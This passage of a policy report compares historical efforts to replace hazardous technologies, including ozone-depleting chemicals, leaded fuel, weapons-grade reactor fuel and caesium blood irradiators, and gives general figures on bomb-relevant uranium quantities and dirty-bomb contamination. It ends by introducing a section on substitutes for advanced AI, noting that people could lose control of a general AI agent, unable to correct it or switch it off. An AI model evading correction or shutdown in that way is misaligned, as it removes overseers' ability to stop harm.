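Exemptions gave all these users more time, but differed in how much of the old technology they allowed and in what would end them. The treaty's exemption for quarantine and pre-shipment, which covers methyl bromide used on traded goods, is a useful comparison with the critical uses.

| Exemption | What it allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | New production or use of stocks | Amount approved for each use, usually yearly |
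| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | New production | None |
| Halon 1301 in aircraft | Use of recycled gas | No new production |
| Leaded aviation gasoline | New production and sale | 2030, or 2032 in Alaska |

Critical uses shrank from more than 15,000 tonnes to almost nothing in twenty years, while quarantine and pre-shipment uses stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year over much the same period. This suggests that the yearly review mattered, although substitution is also harder in quarantine. A few beetles that survive in a shipment could establish a new pest, whereas a farmer can tolerate a few surviving worms, and the importing country often decides which treatment it will accept.

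An exemption can discourage research into substitutes if developers expect it to be renewed. If a substitute cannot be sold until the exemption ends, and the chance of renewal each year is p, the average wait is p/(1 − p) years. That is one year if p is 50 per cent and nine years if p is 90 per cent. Few companies would spend much on a product that might have no customers for nine years. Steadily reducing the exempted amount helps, because part of the market opens each year even if the exemption continues.

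The methyl bromide criteria also created a conflict of interest. Growers supplied much of the evidence on whether alternatives worked, and they could lose their exemption if a trial succeeded. The required research programmes and a panel of outside experts made it harder for growers to exaggerate the difficulty of switching, but American growers could fairly point out that their Mexican competitors had until 2015 to phase out the chemical.

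Stocks of methyl bromide made the shortage less severe than the exemptions suggested. In December 2005 the EPA (2005) let growers use another 611 tonnes from stocks for that year. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that had sued over CFCs, argued that the agency should have made users draw down stocks before allowing so much new production. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 2006, holding that the treaty parties' decisions on exemptions were not enforceable American law. So the treaty's conditions depended partly on how strictly each government applied them.

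For halons, the parties went further and decided in 1993 that industrialised countries needed no new production even for essential uses, because recycled gas would be enough. This kept aircraft safe without adding to the world's halon. The stock has lasted so long that users have felt only weak pressure to find a replacement, though in principle that pressure grows as the stock shrinks. H3R Aviation quotes an American recycler as saying that halon supplies still meet demand without much pressure on prices.

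Deadlines for particular uses did more. *Halon Pressure* (Rosenkrans, 2009) described Europe's proposed deadlines as a sign of impatience with aviation. The resulting law required operators to replace handheld halon extinguishers by the end of 2025, even in existing aircraft, and even though the new ones cost several times as much. The international deadline for cargo holds covers only new types of aircraft whose makers applied for approval after 28 November 2024 (ICAO, 2022). Manufacturers can keep building older types for decades, so this deadline gives them little reason to hurry. Europe requires operators to replace the halon in existing engines and cargo holds, but not until 2040. Handheld extinguishers were also technically easier to replace, so the deadlines explain only part of the difference.

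The rules on leaded aviation fuel go beyond an exemption and require airports that sold it in 2022 to keep it available until the end of 2030. AVweb's *Unleaded Avgas Airport Playbook Lands Before Final FAA Plan* explains that they may stop earlier if an acceptable unleaded fuel approved for nearly all piston aircraft is available. Congress had a good reason, since aircraft that need 100 octane cannot safely use the unleaded fuel UL94. But an airport with one tank cannot offer an unleaded fuel without buying more equipment, and pilots may not switch even where both fuels are sold. AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* reports that one seller at the airport sold about 24 gallons of UL94 in two years, while the airport sold more than a million gallons of leaded fuel.

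*Comments on the Draft Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), by the environmental law group Earthjustice, objected that the government still permits leaded fuel although approved alternatives exist for nearly all piston aircraft. Earthjustice is right about the approvals, but the disputes over G100UL show that an approved fuel may still have problems that appear only in use. The FAA could learn about these problems faster by getting more people to use the new fuels, for example by paying for second tanks at busy airports or subsidising unleaded fuel for aircraft that can already use it safely.

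The early end to the duty to sell leaded fuel could reward the developer of a good substitute, but fuel companies need to know what the government will accept. The FAA is considering whether its future rule should recognise only fuels that have an industry standard. That would exclude G100UL, the only one of the three substitutes that is approved for nearly all aeroplanes, unless GAMI obtained a standard in time. The FAA acknowledges that ending the use of 100LL will require federal regulation, and the EPA's 2023 finding that lead from aircraft endangers public health requires the FAA to write a rule. The FAA does not plan to start writing it until the second phase of the transition, after it has compared the fuels.

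The supply of lead additive could end sooner. According to the FAA, only one company supplies it to the American market, and that company has indicated that it will eventually stop. The company is Innospec, formerly Octel, which spent years defending leaded petrol for cars.

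## Replacing nuclear and radioactive materials that could be used in weapons

The radioactive caesium machines that some hospitals use to treat blood pose little danger to the hospitals themselves, but a thief could steal the caesium and scatter it over a city. Research reactors that run on weapons-grade uranium pose a similar problem, because a thief could use the fuel in a bomb. In both cases the user pays for switching to a substitute and other people get nearly all the benefit, much as in the free-rider model. The user may also think that theft will never happen, or that better locks would cost less. Governments have therefore had to pay users to switch, or cut off their supply of the old material.

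### Why research reactors used weapons-grade uranium

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study the structure of materials, test how metals withstand radiation, and make medical isotopes. The neutrons come from splitting uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and rarely splits. Designers who wanted an intense supply of neutrons from a small core therefore used uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent uranium-235.

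The highly enriched uranium used to fuel some research reactors can also be used in bombs. Uranium is called highly enriched if it contains 20 per cent or more uranium-235, and low-enriched if it contains less. The amount needed for a bomb rises steeply as enrichment falls. A bare sphere of uranium can sustain a chain reaction at about 50 kilograms if it is 93 per cent uranium-235, but it takes several hundred kilograms at 20 per cent. Fresh reactor fuel is only weakly radioactive, so a thief could carry it. From the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied these reactors and their fuel to dozens of countries, and many of the reactors were on university campuses.

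### Denser fuel

Engineers converting a reactor usually want to keep the core the same size, so the new fuel has to hold about as much uranium-235 in the same space. The quantity that matters is:

uranium-235 density = total uranium density × enrichment

Converted reactors generally use uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent, just under the 20 per cent limit for low-enriched uranium. A reactor that used 93 per cent enriched fuel therefore needs about 4.7 times as much uranium in the same volume to keep the same amount of uranium-235 (93 ÷ 19.75). In practice it often needs a little more, because the added uranium-238 absorbs some neutrons.

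Most research reactors use thin fuel plates containing particles of a uranium compound embedded in aluminium. Manufacturers can increase the uranium in a plate by adding more particles until the plate becomes too hard to make. After that, they need a compound with more uranium in it. The table shows how much uranium each low-enriched fuel can hold.

| Low-enriched fuel | Uranium, grams per cm³ | Uranium-235, grams per cm³ | Density of the 93% fuel it can match |
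|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium silicide particles in aluminium | 4.8 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Uranium-molybdenum particles in aluminium | about 8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Solid uranium-molybdenum foil | about 15 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

American regulators accepted the silicide fuel in 1988, and it was good enough for many ordinary reactors. The uranium-molybdenum fuels have taken much longer. Molybdenum keeps uranium metal from swelling too much under irradiation, but in tests in the early 2000s the alloy particles reacted with the aluminium around them, and some plates swelled badly.

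Converting even one small facility can take a lot of work, as it did at Japan's Kyoto University. The university's critical assembly, a very low-power reactor for physics experiments, has three cores. One switched to silicide fuel in 2024. The other two needed a new uranium-molybdenum fuel, which took a decade to develop, according to *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that runs the conversion programme. A Korean institute made the alloy powder, and a French company pressed it into hundreds of pieces and clad them in aluminium. The conversion also benefited the university, because the assembly can now test low-enriched fuels for new kinds of reactor.

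Denser fuel can also be used to build reactors that are harder to convert. Silicide fuel was developed largely to get rid of highly enriched uranium, but Germany's FRM II, which opened near Munich in 2004, used the two together, at densities of up to 3 grams per cubic centimetre. A low-enriched replacement would need a density of about 14 (3 × 4.7), which only the solid foil can reach, so FRM II is one of the hardest reactors to convert.

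### Conversions since 1978

The United States began its conversion programme in 1978. By the end of September 2025 it had converted or confirmed the closure of 111 research reactors and isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Not all of these are substitutions. The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) cites a 2014 budget document that counted 88 of 200 identified reactors as converted or shut. Two years later, Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* put the number converted at 68, so at least a fifth of the 88 had closed instead. Many research reactors were old and had few users, so some countries could do without them.

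The total rose by only 23 in about the next eleven years because the remaining reactors were harder to convert. The National Academies found that no low-enriched fuel could let the current high-performance reactors produce similar neutrons in similar numbers, Nuclear Engineering International reported. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists the reactors for which NNSA and its European partners are developing fuels.

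| Reactor | Latest date or status |
|---|---|
| MIT, University of Missouri and NIST (United States) | New fuel still in qualification in June 2026; NIST no earlier than 2030 |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor (United States) | 2032 in a schedule from 2016, probably out of date |
| Advanced Test Reactor (United States) | Still on 93% fuel, due to run until at least the early 2050s |
| BR2 (Belgium) | Expected in 2026, by a forecast from 2023 |
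| Institut Laue-Langevin (France) and FRM II (Germany) | Waiting for a denser fuel |

The American reactors cannot convert to low-enriched uranium until the solid foil fuel is ready. In 2024 NNSA planned another four years of irradiation tests, after which regulators must approve the fuel. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission notice, *Closed Meeting with DOE NNSA on HEU to LEU Conversion* (2026), shows that in June 2026 officials were still discussing how to qualify it.

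Since 1986 the commission has required the reactors it licenses to convert, but only when a suitable fuel and federal money are both available. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024) quotes a letter in which an official at NIST, the American measurement laboratory, told the commission that his reactor had neither. Because owners only have to convert once someone else has developed and paid for a substitute, the rule puts far less pressure on them than the CFC limits put on chemical companies, which had to meet fixed dates whether or not they had found substitutes. A fixed date would be riskier for reactors, though. If the fuel were late, a university would have to shut its reactor, and a fuel rushed into use could leak radioactive material into the cooling water.

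In 2016 the National Academies recommended a compromise, an interim fuel with 45 per cent uranium-235 or less, according to C&EN's *Civilian Reactors Lag In Conversion*. At 45 per cent, a reactor needs about twice as much uranium (93 ÷ 45), so silicide fuel could replace weapons-grade fuel with a uranium density of up to about 2.3 grams per cubic centimetre. This would have brought some of the benefit decades earlier. But 45 per cent uranium is still weapons-usable, operators would have to redesign and license their cores twice, and some might treat the interim fuel as permanent. The United States still plans to go straight to low-enriched fuel.

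### Molybdenum-99

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive isotope, in tens of millions of scans a year. It comes from the decay of molybdenum-99, which producers make by putting small pieces of uranium, called targets, in a reactor for several days, then dissolving them and extracting the molybdenum. Half of the molybdenum-99 decays every 66 hours, so nobody can stockpile it, and hospitals may soon have to cancel scans if a plant closes. For decades most producers used targets made of highly enriched uranium. Only a few per cent of the uranium-235 split in the reactor, so the waste was still highly enriched.

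Low-enriched targets were technically easier to adopt than low-enriched fuel for a high-performance reactor, and Australia's producer had always used them. The other producers had to process several times as much uranium for the same output and satisfy both nuclear and medical regulators. Their customers also had to amend the approval files for their medicines, as World Nuclear News' *Mo-99 production reaches non-proliferation milestone* notes. Doctors received the same isotope as before.

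The United States had unusual influence because it supplied most of the highly enriched uranium and bought much of the molybdenum. Fornell (2019) explains that the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012 banned new licences, from 2020, to export highly enriched uranium for making medical isotopes. From 2013, Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, paid hospitals an extra $10 for each dose made without highly enriched uranium. South Africa's producer converted to low-enriched uranium in 2017 and the Dutch producer did so in 2018. That left Belgium's National Institute for Radioelements, which applied in August 2019 for enough American uranium to last until March 2020.

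The 2012 law let the government postpone the export ban if patients would otherwise go short, and the government did postpone it. In December 2021 the energy and health secretaries certified that there was enough molybdenum-99 from low-enriched uranium for American patients, which according to NNSA triggered the ban. Exports ended the next month. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) says that the ban, together with an American policy of producing the isotope at home, severely limited the Belgian producer's market. The Belgian producer completed its conversion by March 2023, and all the major producers now use low-enriched targets.

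The certification made it risky to be the last producer to convert. While several producers still needed highly enriched uranium, the United States could not cut them off without harming patients. Each conversion made hospitals less dependent on the remaining producers, so the Belgian producer could no longer count on that dependence to protect its uranium supply. Some of the reactors that irradiate the targets were slower to change their own fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in 2023 five of the six main reactors ran on low-enriched fuel, while Belgium's BR2 did not.

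### Caesium in blood irradiators

White blood cells in donated blood can attack a patient's tissues if the patient's immune system is too weak to destroy the cells. This complication, called graft-versus-host disease, is rare but usually fatal. Blood banks prevent it by irradiating the blood, commonly with 25 to 35 gray, which stops the cells from multiplying. *How Gamma Rays Can Make Blood Transfusions Safer* (Gupta, 2026) describes an Indian machine that delivers up to 11 gray a minute, so a batch takes about two or three minutes.

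Many irradiators use caesium-137, which gives off gamma rays and loses only about 2 per cent of its strength a year. It is usually in the form of caesium chloride, a fine powder that dissolves in water, spreads through air ducts and binds to concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Terrorists could make a dirty bomb from this common medical device* (2019) reports that experts estimate four teaspoons of radioactive caesium could contaminate up to ten square miles of Manhattan. A typical irradiator holds about twice that much. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive, would probably kill few people, but it could make part of a city uninhabitable for months or decades. In May 2019 a small accidental leak from an irradiator in Seattle contaminated 13 people and closed a seven-storey research building.

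An X-ray irradiator makes its radiation with electricity, so it contains no radioactive material that could be stolen. In 2008 an expert panel advised the American government to stop licensing new caesium blood irradiators and withdraw the existing ones, because it judged that X-ray machines worked just as well. The Department of Energy now describes their performance as "equal or superior", although it runs the replacement programme and so has an interest in saying this. Blood irradiation only requires delivering enough radiation to every part of the bag, which both machines can do. The practical differences are in upkeep. An X-ray tube wears out and needs power and cooling, so a blood bank needs a repair contract or a second machine. A caesium source rarely fails, but the required exposure time doubles after 30 years.

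Research laboratories have a better reason to hesitate before replacing caesium irradiators with X-ray machines. The machines' X-rays have less energy than caesium's gamma rays, so they penetrate less deeply and bone absorbs more of them. A biologist who irradiates mice may have to recalibrate an experiment before comparing its results with earlier ones. Some blood banks can avoid using either kind of irradiator for platelets by treating them with a chemical and ultraviolet light, which disables white cells as well as germs.

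### Paying hospitals to switch

After hospitals protested, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to follow the panel's advice, and the Los Angeles Times found that the number of licensed blood irradiators grew over the next decade. The commission also did not require owners to put money aside for disposal, though its top staff official recommended in 2016 that it extend such requirements to caesium irradiators. Without this requirement, caesium machines looked cheaper than they were, and owners had a reason to keep them. NNSA values the removal and disposal of one device at $500,000. If an X-ray machine cost $300,000, a hospital would pay $800,000 in all to replace its caesium irradiator, but it could put off both expenses by keeping the old machine.

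In 2014 NNSA began offering to remove the old machines for free and pay up to half the price of the new ones. In the example, this cuts the hospital's bill from $800,000 to $150,000. In the 2019 defence act, Congress set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027 through voluntary replacement.

The Department of Energy had eliminated 389 of the 436 devices (89 per cent) by 31 December 2025, leaving 47 to remove in two years. NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) adds that the programme was on track and that 94 per cent of the devices were gone or under contract, so about 26 had no contract. The pace should be manageable, since NNSA removed 68 radioactive devices of all kinds in 2025. In April 2026 the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026) reported that South Carolina had become the 13th state or territory free of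 high-risk caesium-137.

The last few owners may still refuse, because the programme is voluntary. The government can tell them that the offer is temporary, since the statute, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, authorises the programme only until 31 December 2027. But owners who expect Congress to extend it lose little by waiting. The goal also excludes research irradiators, which the department wants to eliminate too.

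The subsidy was probably the main reason for the change, since the number of machines had been growing without one. UConn Today's *Irradiator Removal Saves Millions of Dollars While Making Campuses Safer* reports that the University of Connecticut also wanted lower running costs and a safer campus when it gave up four irradiators. The Seattle accident also showed owners that a caesium machine could harm them even without a terrorist attack.

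A thief needs only one radioactive source and will look for the least guarded one. Removing 90% of the machines may therefore reduce the risk by less than 90% if the remaining owners are careless. In 2015, for example, Pennsylvania officials found a poorly secured irradiator in a Philadelphia office building near the Pope's planned motorcade route. Removing machines still eliminates the need to guard them and makes it easier to guard the rest.

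### Where national interests slowed the change

The American government has asked others to give up highly enriched uranium but has found it harder to do so itself. *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026), from Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the Advanced Test Reactor is the only American reactor that can do the tests the Navy needs for its submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy regularly uses more than half of the reactor's capacity. NNSA also tests its new low-enriched fuels there, so the effort to phase out highly enriched uranium currently depends on a reactor that runs on it. Closing the reactor early would delay both the Navy's work and converting other reactors to low-enriched fuel.

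Control over supply has worked only where buyers had no other supplier. A 1992 American law allowed exports of highly enriched fuel only to reactors whose operators agreed to switch to a suitable alternative once one existed. The builders of FRM II obtained their uranium from Russia instead. Russia also had more than 40 per cent of the 74 civilian research reactors that still used highly enriched uranium in 2016, according to C&EN. Russia makes its own fuel, so the United States could offer help but could not cut off its supply.

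The United States has an interest in replacing caesium. The Department of Energy points out that most radioactive material comes from abroad, including from Russia and China, so X-ray machines make hospitals less dependent on imports. Indian hospitals, however, have a domestic supplier. Gupta reports that a unit of India's Department of Atomic Energy still offers a new blood irradiator that takes either cobalt-60 or caesium-137, and will also service it, replenish the source and dispose of it. A gamma source also keeps working through a power cut. An American-style subsidy for the purchase price might therefore not be enough to persuade an Indian hospital to choose an X-ray machine.

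NNSA makes low-enriched fuel for research reactors by diluting highly enriched uranium from surplus stocks, and GAO says the amount set aside for this will run out around 2040. Someone will then have to enrich new uranium to nearly 20 per cent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A plant that makes the safer fuel could therefore bring a country closer to a bomb, so inspectors would have to monitor it.

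Some uses of radioactive material still have no practical substitute. Large plants sterilise medical products with cobalt-60, a metal that emits stronger gamma rays than caesium. The Department of Energy says switching these plants to alternatives is not yet feasible. It plans to demonstrate electron beams, which need no radioactive source, at three American sites. Electrons penetrate less deeply than gamma rays, so companies may have to change how they pack their products. In the meantime, the department is paying for better security at plants that still use cobalt.

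## The conditions that separate success from failure

The world gave up most CFCs within about a decade, but removing lead from petrol everywhere took 35 years after Japan had done it, and airliners still carry halon in their cargo holds. The table compares twelve cases on seven conditions that might explain such differences. Ratings such as "small" and "large" are rough judgements about the period when people were switching or trying to switch.

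| Case | Narrow function | Performance gap | Cost gap | Producers of the old technology | Could they profit from the substitute? | Agreed measure of hazard | Binding rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches | Yes | None after 1898 | Small | Many | Yes | Cases of jaw disease | National bans, US tax | Ended |
| CFCs | Yes, use by use | Small after redesign | Large per kilogram, small per product | About 15 | Yes | Ozone-depletion potential | Dated limits down to zero | Almost ended |
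| Leaded petrol for cars | Yes | Small | Small | Many refiners, few additive makers | Refiners yes, additive makers no | Lead content | National limits and bans | Ended, 1986–2021 |
| Methyl bromide in soil | No, many pests at once | Large on some farms | Varied | Few | Unclear | Ozone-depletion potential | Dated limits, shrinking exemptions | Almost ended |
| Halon in aircraft cargo holds | Yes | Large | New systems needed | Few | Unclear | Ozone-depletion potential | Production ban, use allowed | Still in use |
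| Leaded aviation fuel | Yes | Disputed | Conversions and new tanks | One additive supplier in US | Additive maker no | Lead content | US target of 2030 | Still in use |
| Research reactor fuel | Yes | None to large, by reactor | High, governments pay | Few | Little | Enrichment | Only if fuel and money exist | 111 converted or closed, hardest remain |
| Molybdenum-99 targets | Yes | None for hospitals | Moderate | A handful | Yes | Enrichment | US export ban | Ended at major producers |
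| Caesium blood irradiators, US | Yes | Small | High without subsidy | Few | Unclear | Amount of caesium | None | 89% gone |
| BPA in receipts | Yes | None | Small | Several | Yes | Disputed | EU limit on BPA alone | Similar hazard |
| Asbestos, US | No, many products | Large for old brakes | Varied | Many | Some | Cancer deaths | Ban mostly overturned, new one in 2024 | Almost ended |
| Fossil-fuel electricity | Yes | Depends on storage | Old plants still cheap to run | Many | Some | Tonnes of carbon dioxide | Weak or local | First structural fall in 2025 |

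Wherever use ended or nearly ended, something besides the substitute pushed people to switch. This was usually a ban or a tightening limit, but it was mostly lawsuits for asbestos in the United States and a subsidy for caesium irradiators.

Nearly every case involves a technology with a narrow function and an agreed measure of hazard, so these two conditions do little to separate the successes from the rest. Methyl bromide and asbestos had too many different uses for a single product to replace them, but people nearly stopped using them by finding substitutes for one use at a time. Having few producers helps when governments are negotiating a treaty, but it also seems to matter less than the CFC case suggests. Many companies made matches and refined petrol, and national bans still worked in both industries.

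The performance gap between a hazardous technology and its substitute fits the outcomes better. The best evidence comes from comparing two uses of the same hazardous material. Halon did the same damage to ozone in a computer room as in an aircraft, and the same treaty covered both. Owners of computer rooms switched because they could accept heavier equipment, but aircraft makers could not accept the extra weight. Lead was phased out of car fuel long before aviation fuel, and isotope producers gave up weapons-grade uranium more easily than operators of high-performance reactors did. In each pair, the hazardous material remains in the use with the larger performance gap.

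Methyl bromide is a partial exception, because its use shrank in soil, where there were yearly limits, but not in quarantine, where there were none. The difference in the rules probably mattered as well as the gap.

### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to Johnston (2018). He meant using engineering to get round problems that people usually think of as social or political. In a 2008 essay for *Nature*, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to work out when such fixes succeed. They compared vaccination, which has made great progress against disease, with the teaching of reading, where a century of research has produced no dominant method. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from Sarewitz's own university, sets out their three rules:

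1. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system, whereas a reading method depends on how people apply it.
2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. The clear benefits of vaccines help doctors, parents, insurers and regulators to act together, and vaccination has kept advancing despite persistent opposition.
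3. Research helps most when it improves a standard technical core that already exists. The first vaccine is more than two centuries old and came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom. Researchers have been improving on it ever since.

Sarewitz and Nelson think that when a problem does not fit these rules, governments should present research on it as a long-term exploration that may well fail.

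The rule about cause and effect helps explain why substitutes can do more than safety measures. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, so it does not harm ozone even when a mechanic handles it carelessly, whereas recovering CFCs depends on every mechanic being careful. BPS does not meet the rule because it retains the part of the molecule that made BPA suspect.

The rule about clear criteria fits aviation fuel. Everybody agrees on how to measure octane, but not on whether G100UL damages fuel tanks, and this dispute has made the fuel harder to sell. A criterion can also be clear but incomplete. HFC-134a has an ozone-depletion potential of zero, but it warms the climate.

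The rule about a standard core fits HFC-134a, which works in a modified version of the old refrigerator. It fits less well where companies abandoned the old core, as electronics makers did when they stopped washing circuit boards. Halon in cargo holds roughly satisfies all three rules, since there are agreed fire tests and putting out fires with gas is well understood, but it is still used there after decades of research. Leaded petrol also satisfied them, yet it stayed in use for decades after refiners had the substitute. The rules cover whether research is likely to produce a fix, but not whether people will adopt it.

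Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory to guide him and no standard core to improve. The paper proposes using the rules to screen out unpromising technologies. Experts would score each technology from 0 to 1 on each of the three rules, and a zero on any rule would make the combined score zero. Multiplying the scores meets the paper's conditions for combining them, so a technology with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get about 0.16. But this screen would probably have rejected Volta's battery, so a government that used it should keep some money for technologies that don't pass the screen.

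Sarewitz and Nelson also applied their rules to climate change. According to a blog post about their essay, *Three rules for technological fixes*, they thought research on removing carbon dioxide from the air would be more productive than work on low-carbon energy. That judgement now looks wrong, since solar power meets most new electricity demand and air capture has done nothing comparable. Solar power arguably satisfied the rules all along, because it had a standard cell whose output anyone could measure. Evidently, people can apply the rules carefully and still choose the wrong technology.

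### Sandberg's conditions

Sandberg adopts the three rules and adds conditions for differential technology development as a whole. People must be able to predict what a technology will do, which is easiest when its effects are direct and hardest for general-purpose technologies. Research funding must be able to speed up the technology's development, and he thinks it often can if the technology is simple or neglected. The technology must also reduce the risk in practice and spread widely, and it must be possible to make the technology itself safe. He warns that people may prefer an appealing alternative that leaves the risk unchanged, a description that largely fits BPS.

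He also thinks it helps to have many people judging a technology, because a good project needs only one of them to back it. If ten manufacturers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of trying a new refrigerator, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Greenpeace benefited from this when the large German manufacturers turned it down and a failing East German one agreed. But having many judges is a disadvantage when all of them must agree. An aviation fuel may need a regulator, a standards body, fuel sellers and aircraft owners to accept it. If each is independently 80 per cent likely to do so, the chance that all four do is 41 per cent (0.8⁴).

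Sandberg also reviewed attempts to ban technologies, from margarine to blinding lasers. He found that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail when many people want a technology that is cheap to make and hard to monitor. CFC factories were large and visible, but nearly everyone wanted what CFCs did, and no single body could enforce a worldwide ban. Substitutes probably made up for this, because hardly anyone except the owners of old equipment then still wanted CFCs themselves.

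### Was the Montreal Protocol exceptional?

In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2000) argued that the CFC phase-out had unusual advantages. The chemicals were specific, mostly man-made and used in a limited range of industries. The scientific uncertainty was easier to resolve than it is likely to be for similar problems. Governments could align the main producers' interests with a phase-out fairly simply. The countries most worried about ozone depletion had also caused most of the damage, so they could make a large difference by regulating their own companies. Climate change has few of these advantages.

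Some of these conditions are clearer in hindsight. The University of Melbourne's *Saving the ozone layer* notes that the science became firmer only after governments had negotiated the initial framework, and that early conclusions greatly underestimated the ozone loss. The negotiators did not know the uncertainty would be easy to resolve, and they wrote a treaty they could tighten or loosen.

DeSombre herself makes much of the case against the view that Montreal was simply lucky. Like Dugoua, she rejects the belief that substitutes were ready in 1987, and she argues that such expensive chemicals were worth developing only because the treaty guaranteed them a market. A US tax on ozone-depleting chemicals then narrowed the price gap. The tax began in 1990 at $1.37 per pound of CFC-11, with other chemicals taxed in proportion to their ozone-depletion potential. By 1995 the rate was $5.35, and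 the tax had roughly tripled the price of many of these chemicals.

Halons had fewer ready substitutes, so Congress exempted them from the tax in 1990 and capped it at 25 cents per pound for the next three years. At the full 1990 rate, a halon ten times as damaging as CFC-11 would have cost an extra $13.70 per pound, enough to put its producers out of business immediately. The tax could help existing substitutes compete, but the government had to wait where there were none.

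The treaty's designers also had to attract countries that trade restrictions might not have persuaded to join. Of the developing countries that produced these chemicals, only Mexico signed at first. China and India could have traded with each other outside the treaty, and DeSombre credits the Multilateral Fund with bringing them in. Zhao and Ortolano's *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* adds that China wanted to appear responsible and that the agency in charge wanted more authority.

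These measures created new problems. The tax made legal CFCs expensive while developing countries could still produce them, so smugglers had both customers and a supply. DeSombre reports that in some American ports, smuggled CFCs were second in value only to narcotics. Most went into car air conditioners, which cost $200 to $800 to convert. She expected the trade to fade as people scrapped those cars. The Fund also gave countries a reason to expand production before being paid to stop. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, and the Fund's committee refused.

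In 2000 DeSombre did not know whether developing countries would carry out their phase-outs. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 they had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by more than 87 per cent and virtually ended their use of CFCs and halons.

This supports the view that the Montreal Protocol's design mattered, but other cases show the limits of good design. The treaty also covers aircraft halons, yet airlines still use them. The UN climate treaty, like the Protocol, promises money to developing countries, but it has not produced a comparable phase-out of fossil fuels. The Protocol's design seems to have worked best where substitutes were within reach.

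### What policy can change

Some conditions depend on nature, not policy. A molecule without chlorine happens to boil at nearly the same temperature as CFC-12, but no law can guarantee that a gas as light and effective as halon exists. Nature also determines whether one country's emissions harm others. As the OECD points out, ozone-depleting gases do the same damage wherever people release them, so a cut in one country helped every country.

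Market structure is easier to change than it looks, and a condition that seems like luck at the time of a treaty may be the result of an earlier policy. The aerosol bans of the 1970s helped make CFCs less profitable, which later made DuPont more willing to give them up. The American match industry could switch together only after Diamond gave up its patent.

Policy can also affect the performance gap. A safety code that bans all flammable refrigerants rules out propane, but one that only limits the amount of gas may allow it. Governments have the most direct control over deadlines, taxes, subsidies, common tests and the size of exemptions. These tools can lead people to adopt a substitute that is nearly good enough and give companies a reason to improve it.

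### Limits of the evidence

The cases are few and not independent. CFCs, halons and methyl bromide are covered by the same treaty, one American agency runs the programmes for reactor fuel, isotopes and irradiators, and lead in car fuel and aircraft fuel has much the same history. That leaves about seven independent cases. If each of the seven conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and the table could cover at most twelve of them.

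Several causes also tend to occur together. In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs in the uses that had substitutes and left the rest alone. If regulators often do this, strict rules will coincide with good results partly because those uses already had better substitutes. Comparing different uses of the same material helps, but regulators also chose the rules for those uses based on which had substitutes.

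Successes are also easier to find than failures. Koretsky and Stegmaier observe that scholars have mostly studied how new technologies emerge and have only recently begun to study how old ones decline. Suppose that 20 of 100 substitution attempts succeed, and historians write about all the successes but only a tenth of the failures. Readers would then know of 20 successes and 8 failures, and might think the strategy works 71 per cent of the time. The table includes some failures and unfinished cases, but mostly well-known ones. It leaves out hazards that nobody tried to replace and substitutes that companies abandoned in the laboratory.

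All twelve cases also had at least a candidate substitute, so they cannot show what people would do without one. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on three cases in which people held back from a valuable technology. Many countries restricted nuclear power, climate scientists and activists discouraged research on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere, and medical ethics boards made it rare to test vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers. Korzekwa attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially when regulation backed them.

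Coal plants could replace nuclear power, and ordinary vaccine trials could replace human challenge trials, but by Korzekwa's account restricting these two technologies led to many deaths. Geoengineering to cool the planet had no close substitute. So people sometimes give up a technology even when the alternative is worse or there is none. Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone could have captured the benefits. Most would have gone to the public, so the companies and governments that held back may not have given up much.

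## What has been proposed as a substitute for advanced AI

A substitute for advanced AI would have to do what people want from advanced AI without the property that makes it dangerous. The danger here comes from highly capable, general AI agents. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of its own actions, such as running code or using websites, and a general agent can do this for most of the tasks that people do. People could lose control of such an agent and be unable to correct it or switch it off while it causes serious harm. Someone could also misuse it, for example to design a weapon.

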